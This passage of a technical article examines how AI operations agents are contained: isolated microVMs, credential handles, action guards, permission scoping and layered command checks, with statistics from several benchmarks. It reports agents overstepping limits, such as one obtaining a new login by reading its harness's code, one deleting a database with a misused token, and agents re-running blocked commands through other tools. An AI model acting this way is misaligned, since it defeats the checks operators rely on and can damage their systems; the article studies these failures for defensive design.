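The agent's first design had this last weakness because the harness, the tools, the credentials and the code that the model wrote all shared one machine. Coding assistants often work this way, but a person is usually watching them. In the GitHub case, the agent learned how to obtain a new login by reading the harness's source code.

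Microsoft now assumes that the agent will eventually do whatever its environment permits, by accident or because someone misled it. The redesign therefore puts four layers of control where the agent can't change them.

### A separate machine and credentials it can't keep

The first layer keeps the harness and the model's reasoning in a trusted environment and runs tools and model-written code in a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly. Each agent has its own microVM. Microsoft chose microVMs over containers because containers on one host share its kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent can install packages and start programs inside its microVM, but outbound traffic is denied by default, and the agent can't change that rule.

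Blocking unfamiliar destinations doesn't protect credentials, because an attacker with a stolen GitHub token would use it at GitHub, which the agent also has to reach. The second layer therefore lets the agent use credentials without holding them. When kubectl requests a credential, it receives a handle, a string that is useless outside Microsoft's system. Kubectl includes the handle in its request, and a proxy outside the microVM checks that the handle belongs to this tool call, this destination and this operation, and has not been used before. If these checks pass, the proxy replaces the handle with a real, short-lived credential and forwards the request.

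At PocketOS, the agent deleted a database using a token intended for managing custom domains. A handle issued for a domain change wouldn't have worked for a deletion. But the PocketOS agent found its token in a file, and Microsoft's agent can also come across passwords in files, logs and command output. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets before they reach the model, though it can only remove the ones it recognises.

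Microsoft's older documentation doesn't fully match this description. *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)* lists "unrestricted" as the default network setting for customers as of June 2026, which lets the agent reach any address on the internet. The security overview from the same month describes a service that issues a short-lived token to each tool's process, while the August account says real credentials never enter the microVM. The product may have changed over the summer, but a customer should check the network setting before relying on it.

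### What the risk of a command depends on

Neither of these layers would have prevented the deallocation, since the agent used a permitted route and a valid credential. Microsoft argues that no policy can classify such an action from the command alone, because its risk depends on three things:

- **The operation.** Restarting a machine is less disruptive than deallocating it.
- **The target.** A disposable test machine matters less than one that production depends on.
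- **The evidence.** The agent may have shown that a machine is unresponsive, or a check may be missing or invented.

The third layer is a guard, separate from the agent's reasoning, that scores each proposed action on all three. It lets low-risk actions with current evidence run, while an action on a critical target or with insufficient evidence waits for a person. For example, the agent could deallocate a test machine by itself after five successful checks, but it would have to wait if a check was missing or if production depended on the machine.

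The earlier checks use less of this information. A signature covers the operation, and a policy list can also cover the target if the command names it. CARE scores the operation and the files it touches. None of these checks has access to the results of the agent's investigation.

The evidence is also the hardest input to handle safely, because most of it comes from tool results, where outsiders can plant instructions. Anthropic withholds tool results from its judge for this reason. A guard that reads log lines to decide whether a machine is idle is exposed to the same attack, and Microsoft doesn't explain how its guard deals with it.

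The harness can check some evidence without a model. In the deallocation case, it could have recorded which of the five checks had succeeded and refused the command until all five had. This only works for procedures that somebody has written down in advance, as this one was.

### Reads run, writes wait, deletes are blocked

Microsoft is still building the guard and calls this layer the least settled part of the design. For now, its production rule is that the agent may read without approval, needs approval for every change, and can't delete anything. Microsoft concedes that the rule treats all changes alike, so restarting a test service needs the same approval as draining a production node.

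The rule for customers is looser. According to Microsoft's documentation on run modes, an agent waits for approval before changing Azure infrastructure in Review mode but not in Autonomous mode. As of June 2026, Autonomous was the default for incident response plans and scheduled tasks. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, so customers who follow that advice have to change the default. It also suggests starting in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous only for the kinds of task whose proposals people consistently approve.

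The block on deletion is firmer. Microsoft says the agent never runs `delete` and `remove` commands in Azure's command-line client and directs users to the Azure portal instead. It also blocks every command for Key Vault, where Azure customers store passwords and keys. But an operation such as deallocation can be disruptive without being called a deletion.

Customers can add their own lists of commands to allow, ask about or deny. Microsoft's documentation on these lists describes two exceptions that could weaken them:

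- Any user can add an allow rule for a single conversation, and a matching command then runs immediately, even in Review mode. Only administrators can approve actions, yet someone who isn't an administrator could apparently use such a rule to skip the approval. A denial set for the whole agent still applies.
- Administrators can install a hook, which may be a script or an LLM judge, that runs before the lists. If the hook returns "allow", it overrides even a denial set for the whole agent.

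In Aurora, a judge can block more commands but can't undo an existing block. An Azure administrator who installs an LLM judge as a hook can get the same effect by letting it deny a command or give no opinion, but never return "allow".

Microsoft also says it recently closed two gaps. The agent could repeat a blocked action through another tool that bypassed the checks, and an outside MCP server could expand what its tools did after customers connected it. Microsoft publishes no miss rate or false-block rate for the old rule or the new guard.

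### Whose authority a shared agent uses

A company's engineers often share one agent even though they have different permissions. This can make the agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its own greater authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Suppose a contractor isn't allowed to restart production services but the agent is. If the contractor asks the agent for a restart, Azure accepts the request because the agent's credentials are valid.

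Shared memory makes this worse. The contractor could tell the agent that certain machines are always safe to deallocate, and the agent might act on that weeks later while working for an administrator.

Microsoft's fourth layer limits the agent to the authority of the person asking. That person's role determines which tools the agent has, which systems and memories it can reach, which credentials the proxy will supply and which actions need approval. The harness sets these limits before the model starts reasoning. The environment may narrow the person's authority further, but the agent may never widen it.

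According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, the agent tries its own identity first and asks an administrator to lend theirs for one operation only if its own lacks permission. The documented procedure doesn't check whether the person who made the request has fewer permissions than the agent. In Review mode, writes still need an administrator's approval, but reads run immediately, so a contractor could probably get the agent to read logs that the contractor isn't allowed to see.

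A newer version avoids the problem for simple investigations. Microsoft's *azure sre agent*, a page of product announcements, describes a read-only agent that uses the identity of the person using it and has been in preview since November 2026.

The confused deputy problem is also why separate policy lists aren't enough for separate tenants, such as the online shop that lets its repair agent remove servers and the clinic that forbids it. The harness has to select the policy list, credentials and memory together, based on who is asking. If the tenants shared memory, the agent could learn at the shop that unresponsive servers are safe to remove, then apply that lesson at the clinic, where it would be disastrous.

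Microsoft gives each Azure SRE Agent customer a separate database and each agent its own sandbox, storage and identity, so the problem arises mainly among colleagues who share an agent.

### IAM conditions on AWS

AWS enforces its limits at the service that owns the resource. Its managed MCP servers label requests, and IAM rules restrict what the labelled requests can do. An administrator can set such a rule for a whole organisation. In one of AWS's examples, a rule denies every action that arrives through a managed MCP server, regardless of the credentials' permissions.

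These rules still apply when an earlier check fails, as IAM's did when AWS's older server skipped its policy list. They also address part of the confused deputy problem, since an agent using an engineer's credentials can have fewer rights than the engineer. Microsoft points customers to AWS's label for the connector that lets Azure SRE Agent work in AWS accounts.

An IAM rule can cover the operation, the target and the route a request took, but it can't directly require evidence. To add that requirement, a team could have a separate program run the safety checks and tag the machines that pass. The IAM rule would then permit a shutdown only for tagged machines. This works only if the agent can't change the tags itself and the program removes them once the results are out of date.

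### Google's gateway for repairs

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues at Google, describes a design that uses more information about the state of production. Its agent, AI Operator, is the first to respond to production alerts. It may repair minor incidents by itself but needs a person's approval for critical operations.

AI Operator never runs its repairs directly. It picks one from a list of available tools, such as moving traffic away from a group of servers, and sends a request to a separate gateway called Actus. The gateway turns the request into a concrete plan and checks it:

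1. It does a dry run, which predicts the plan's effect without changing anything. Google requires every system that agents can change to support this.
2. It confirms that the action concerns an open incident.
3. It checks whether another action is already in progress that might conflict.
4. It assesses the risk under current conditions. Moving traffic away from some servers may be safe on a quiet night and dangerous at peak load.

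If the risk is high or production is behaving abnormally, the gateway sends the plan to a person, even if the agent had asked to run it without approval. The gateway later checks whether the repair worked. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that stops every agent's actions at once. Google's agents have their own identities and receive permissions only when they need them. Automatic limits stop an agent that gets stuck in a loop.

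Because AI Operator chooses from a fixed list, the gateway doesn't have to interpret arbitrary shell commands. But AI Operator can't make repairs that aren't on the list. By contrast, Microsoft's agent can run almost any command in Azure's client.

Google's gateway might have stopped Microsoft's deallocation of the machine, since an outage of the logging service could count as abnormal. But a dry run would have confirmed only that the machine would shut down, without showing whether anyone still needed it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but they don't report how often the gateway misses a harmful action or delays a harmless one.

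### What isolation costs

Limits in the environment work best when the agent needs few permissions, but repair work often needs many. Microsoft offers two permission levels. At the lower level, the agent can read but must use an administrator's permissions for every repair, which brings back the manual step that Microsoft wanted to avoid. At the higher level, the agent receives contributor roles that let it change resources of the types found in the groups it manages. An administrator can write a narrower role, but that role may not cover the component where an outage starts.

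Azure accepts any command within those permissions, whether or not it is sensible. A role without the right to deallocate machines would have prevented the incident, but it would also have blocked every deallocation the team wanted. Microsoft avoids having to separate useful deletions from harmful ones by forbidding the agent to delete anything, so a person has to carry out even a deletion that would end an outage.

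A company can route the agent's traffic through its own network and firewall, but it has to keep the firewall up to date because services such as GitHub use large sets of addresses that change often. Microsoft warns that "a firewall that doesn't stay current breaks the agent". Customers can let some traffic bypass their network in the meantime, which weakens the restriction. In the preview version, kubectl commands on a private cluster have a 60-second time limit and can return at most 512 kilobytes of output, so a long log may be incomplete.

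These faults can leave the agent without enough evidence. If the firewall blocks the logging service, the agent reports the failure and continues investigating with the tools it can still reach. To the agent, a blocked logging service may look much like the outage that preceded the deallocation. A team that tightens network limits therefore has more reason to require complete evidence before the agent makes a change.

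### What restrictions do to task completion

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much work agents still finish under restrictions of this kind. The study ran 12 coding agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with three attempts per task at each of three levels of restriction. The open level gave agents full administrator (root) rights and unrestricted network access. The middle level removed only the administrator rights. The strictest level also limited the network to a fixed list of domains, made most of the file system read-only and closed the remaining ways to gain privileges.

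At the strictest level, success rates fell for all 12 agents, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had both the smallest drop in success rate and the largest rise in cost.

Seven tasks were impossible at the strictest level because they required something that the restrictions forbid. For the other 82, Davidovich and colleagues confirmed that a permitted solution existed:

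| Outcome on the 82 solvable tasks | Open | No administrator rights | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights accounted for about three quarters of the drop in success. The strictest level's limits on the network, files and privileges together lowered success by only another 1.8 points.

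The agents rarely gave up when they hit a limit. Davidovich and colleagues ran one agent 100 times on each of two tasks, at both the open and the strictest level, to see what it did instead. At the strictest level, the typical cost roughly tripled on both tasks, while success held steady on one and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Almost all of the extra cost came from building workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source when the agent couldn't download it.

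During a repair, this persistence would lengthen the outage. It also makes an incomplete restriction riskier, because an agent that keeps trying other routes is more likely to find one that nobody has blocked, such as the second tool that got past Microsoft's checks.

The benchmark measures how much restrictions hinder agents, not whether they prevent harm. Its tasks are mostly programming and data work, so the percentages don't carry over to repairs on a cluster. The agents weren't told about the restrictions and saw only ordinary errors when they hit them. If a refusal includes an explanation, as Aurora's does, the agent may waste less effort on workarounds, but Davidovich and colleagues didn't test this.

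They did find a way to predict where restrictions cause trouble, which was to run each task's reference solution at the strictest level, without an agent. On the 50 tasks whose solution still worked, the agents' success rate barely changed (73.8% to 71.8%). On the 32 that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. An operations team could similarly replay its past repairs in a copy of the system with the proposed limits switched on. The repairs that fail would show which permissions the agent needs and which jobs to leave to people.

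## What happens to errors when the checks are combined

Most deployments run more than one check on a command, so they need a rule for what happens when the checks give different results. Aurora blocks a command if any check flags it. In Claude Code's auto mode and in CARE, a later check can cancel an earlier one's block. Aurora's rule lets fewer unsafe commands through but blocks more safe ones, and the rule in auto mode and CARE has the opposite effect.

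### When any check can block

If any check can block, a dangerous command gets through only when every check misses it, but one mistaken check is enough to stop a harmless command. Call the miss rates of two checks m₁ and m₂ and their false-block rates f₁ and f₂. If their errors are independent:

**combined miss rate = m₁ × m₂**

**combined false-block rate = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂)**

When the false-block rates are small, the combined rate is close to their sum. Three checks that each block 1% of harmless commands block 2.97% of them when combined. Over 50 harmless commands, the chance of at least one false block rises from about 39% with one check to about 78% with three.

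In CARE's test, the 22 regular expressions caught 17.27% of the dangerous commands and blocked no harmless ones, while the LLM judge caught 67.27% of the dangerous commands and blocked 11.25% of the harmless ones. The regular expressions therefore missed 82.73% of the dangerous commands, and the judge missed 32.73%. If these misses were independent, the two checks together would miss 27.1%, the product of the two rates. The false-block rate would stay at 11.25%, because the regular expressions add no false blocks.

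Without the assumption of independence, the combined miss rate could be anywhere from 15.5% to 32.7%. It is 15.5% if the two checks never catch the same command, because together they then catch 84.5%. It stays at the judge's 32.7% if the regular expressions catch only commands that the judge also catches.

Liu and colleagues don't report how many commands got past both checks, but their results for each type of command narrow the possible range. On the 80 commands that reach outside the workspace, the regular expressions caught one and the judge missed 40, so at least 39 got past both. Adding up the lower and upper limits for all seven types puts the combined miss rate between 20.5% and 32.7%. For the 26 destructive commands alone, it is between 0% and 15.4%.

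An average miss rate can therefore mislead a team that cares mainly about one kind of command. An input rail misses every deletion that follows from an ordinary request, so adding one to other checks doesn't lower the combined miss rate for those deletions.

### When a later check can overrule an earlier one

In this arrangement, a second check reviews what the first one blocked and releases some of it. Let d be the share of the blocked dangerous commands that it releases, and h the share of the blocked harmless ones:

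**combined miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × d**

**combined false-block rate = f₁ × (1 − h)**

The combined miss rate can't be lower than the first check's, because the reviewer never receives the commands that the first check allowed. A good reviewer releases nearly all the harmless commands it receives and almost none of the dangerous ones.

According to Anthropic's March figures for auto mode, the reasoning stage allowed about 95% of the harmless actions that the quick stage had flagged and about 11% of the dangerous ones. For an agent that issues 10,000 commands a month, 10 of them dangerous, that means about 810 fewer false blocks and about one more missed dangerous command. This is worthwhile if the missed command deletes a test branch, but probably not if it deletes a production database.

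The fraction of dangerous commands that CARE's judge releases, d, depends heavily on the commands. In the main test, the judge released none of the 167 dangerous commands that the static rules had blocked, but it released 92 of the 324 attack commands written by an agent (28%).

A team can limit this risk by making some blocks final. In CARE, the judge normally can't review a command that writes to a protected path or touches stored credentials. When Liu and colleagues removed that restriction, the judge reviewed 88 commands instead of 23 and released 13 dangerous ones. The extra reviews increased misses without changing the false-block rate.

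The same two checks give very different results depending on how they are combined. If a command were blocked only when both the judge and the regular expressions flagged it, there would be no false blocks, but about 88% of the dangerous commands would get through, assuming the two checks' errors are independent.

### False blocks over a whole investigation

An agent that needs 50 harmless commands has 50 chances of a false block. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is:

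**1 − (1 − f)⁵⁰**

At auto mode's 0.4%, this is about 18%. At the 11.25% of the LLM judge in CARE's test, it is over 99%.

The 0.4% rate comes from real tool calls by Anthropic's employees and the 11.25% rate comes from a collection of shell commands, so comparing them doesn't show that auto mode's judge is better.

False blocks also tend to cluster in practice. If a judge wrongly blocks a restart of one service, it will probably block a restart of the next. At the same average rate, clustering means that more investigations have no false blocks and the others have several.

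### Why errors overlap

Multiplying miss rates is correct only if one check's miss makes another's no more likely. For two checks applied to the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation:

**combined miss rate = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))**

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. It is zero when the misses are independent and positive when the checks tend to miss the same commands. For the regular expressions and the judge in CARE's test, a correlation of 0.2 would raise the combined miss rate from 27.1% to 30.6%.

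Misses can overlap for several reasons:

- **The checks use the same model.** They may then have the same blind spots.
- **They read the same text.** A deletion inside a script gets past signatures and policy lists alike.
- **They lack the same fact.** If the first judge's input doesn't show what a staging namespace contains, a second judge with the same input is unlikely to help.
- **Some commands are simply harder to classify.** Two checks built in completely different ways can still both fail on them.

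Combining checks helps less when their errors are correlated. If any check can block a command, more dangerous commands get through when the checks miss the same ones. If a later check can overrule an earlier one, it corrects fewer false blocks when both checks wrongly block the same safe commands.

### A test on agent actions

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often checks on agent actions fail together. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a check should block. The checks were 174 regular-expression rules from his own system, AgentTrust, and four LLM judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Each check received only the proposed action.

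| Pair of checks | Miss rates alone | Expected together if independent | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The rules and the judge behaved almost exactly as independent checks would. The two judges together missed nearly five times as many dangerous actions as the product of their individual miss rates would predict, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.43 between their errors.

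Yang also converts each pair of checks into an equivalent number of independent checks by dividing the logarithm of the pair's combined miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the two checks' miss rates. The two judges in the table are equivalent to about 1.3 independent checks. Across all the pairs, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 independent checks, and the rules with one judge to 1.8 to 2.1. A further judge from a third company gave the same pattern.

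A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other checks. Adding a set of cloud rules reduced the rule-based check's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting a referral to a human as a miss, but the new rules caught none of the dangerous actions that a group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns caught a few of them, though it missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions when used alone.

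The part of the test most relevant to operations work is a separate set of 189 cases that includes cloud permissions, infrastructure code and databases. Most of each check's misses occurred in this set, where the rules alone missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions. The rules and judges also failed together more often on this set, at a rate about midway between those expected from independent and fully overlapping errors. The near-perfect independence in the full test may therefore not hold for an organisation's own cloud commands. Yang had also tuned the rules on one of the other sets and patched them after failures on another.

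Nobody tried to evade the checks in this test. An attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them, and may also be able to mislead the judge.

The results depend on whether a referral to a human counts as a catch or a miss. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person instead of blocking them, and Yang found that counting referrals as catches rather than misses reversed five conclusions. Testers in Anthropic's approval study rarely blocked dangerous commands, so a team can't assume that every referral ends in a block.

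### Would a judge from another company help?

Several studies outside operations work also find that language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. When two models both answered a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

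*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. People disagree about some of these questions, so the overlap may be smaller for commands with a clear right answer.

The evidence is mixed on whether models from different providers make less correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three models from Google. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

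Hossain and colleagues found that leading models and small open ones differed much more, with a correlation of only 0.07 between their errors. Pairing a strong judge with a small one might therefore catch more than pairing two strong ones. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time on a task where guessing gives 50%. If a judge that weak could block commands by itself, its false blocks would probably outweigh the benefit.

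Most teams would gain more from adding a different kind of check than from adding a second judge. In Yang's test, three judges missed some dangerous actions, and the rules caught about four times as many of these as a fourth judge did when referrals to a human counted as misses. When referrals counted as catches, the rules caught about one and a half times as many.

The errors of an agent and its judge overlap in the same way. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. This supports the concern that a judge running on the agent's own model will miss more of the agent's mistakes than a test on other commands would suggest.

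### How each check fails

| Check | What it reads | Typical miss | Typical false block | Delay | When it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input rail | The user's message, or tool results in some systems | A dangerous command that follows from an ordinary request | A pasted command or log that resembles an attack | About 95 ms with a local model | Aurora's refuses the message |
| Signatures | The command's text | A deletion made with an ordinary administrator's tool | A repair that resembles an attacker's technique | 5 ms or less | Depends on the product; CARE blocks text it can't parse if it contains a high-risk word |
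| Policy lists | The command's text, or the operation it names | An operation that nobody put on the denylist, or an allowlist entry that is too broad | A harmless operation that nobody put on the allowlist | No published figure; probably a few milliseconds at most | AWS's older server let everything through |
| LLM judge | The command, often with the user's request | The right operation on the wrong target | A legitimate repair that looks destructive | 46 ms with a local model, 200–500 ms in Aurora | Aurora and auto mode block the command |

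The delays were measured on different machines, so they can't be compared fairly. The input rail's figure also comes from CARE's test, which applied the rail to shell commands instead of user messages.

If any single check can block a command, a harmless command has to pass all of them. The delays add up when the checks run one after another, but checks that run at the same time take only as long as the slowest one. An overruling check delays only the commands it reviews. In CARE's main test, the median delay was 0.24 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% of commands were delayed by at least 50.6 milliseconds, mostly because the judge had to review them.

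Outages also combine differently. If four checks fail closed and each is independently down 1% of the time, at least one is down 3.9% of the time, and the agent can't run anything during those periods. If the input rail and the judge use the same provider, they tend to go down together, which reduces the total time lost.

If a check that can overrule an earlier block fails closed, the block stays in place. For example, if only the reasoning stage of auto mode stopped working, the false-block rate would return to the quick stage's 8.5%.

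The setting that decides what a judge does with an unreadable answer is easy to overlook. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, CARE's judge and the separate LLM judge used the same model, but when the model's answer was unreadable, CARE's judge blocked the command and the separate judge allowed it.

Measuring each check accurately may not be enough to predict how the whole system behaves. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate measurements of seven chatbot safeguards that the full set would refuse 60% of the harmless requests in their test. The assembled system refused 83%. One possible reason is that some safeguards alter the prompt that the next one receives. Operations agents have a similar problem, because a warning or error message from one check can change the next command the agent issues.

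### HarnessSecurity-Bench

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested security settings in six complete coding harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. All six used the same model, GLM-5.2. The 23 tasks combined legitimate work with planted material, such as maintenance notes that presented a harmful step as necessary. Fixed checks recorded how much of the legitimate work the agent completed and how many of the intended harmful effects occurred.

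Zhu and colleagues switched one mechanism on and off at a time and left the other settings alone. These are the totals for harnesses that allowed both settings:

| Mechanism | Harmful effects, off | Harmful effects, on | Legitimate work completed, off | Legitimate work completed, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command allowlist | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
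| Injection filter (one harness) | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |
| A model reviews permission requests | 95.6% | 29.2% | 95.4% | 77.1% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |

Multiplying these rates would not reliably predict the combined effect of several mechanisms. Each mechanism was tested on its own two to four tasks, so the denylist's 1.3% and the allowlist's 50.0% refer to different attacks. The percentages are also rates of harmful effects, not of missed commands.

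In these results, a mechanism's effect depended on the harness around it. The allowlist reduced harmful effects by 76.7 percentage points in Claude Code but by only 5 in gptme, an open-source agent. With the same model reviewing permission requests, harmful effects occurred in 81.7% of cases in Codex CLI and in none in Qwen Code, but Qwen Code completed only half of the legitimate work, compared with 95.4% in Codex CLI. One likely reason is that the harnesses send different actions for review.

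The denylist increased the amount of legitimate work completed because some attacks also spoiled the agent's output. For example, blocking an attack that would have copied a signing key into a report kept the report usable. By contrast, network isolation blocked necessary downloads as well as harmful connections.

In one run with the allowlist on, Qwen Code's harness blocked an unauthorised checking program. The agent then ran the same program through Python, which the list allowed, and all the harmful effects in that task occurred. A judge that received the program's contents might have stopped it, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test that combination. Measuring what the judge adds would require running the same tasks with neither check, each one alone, and both.
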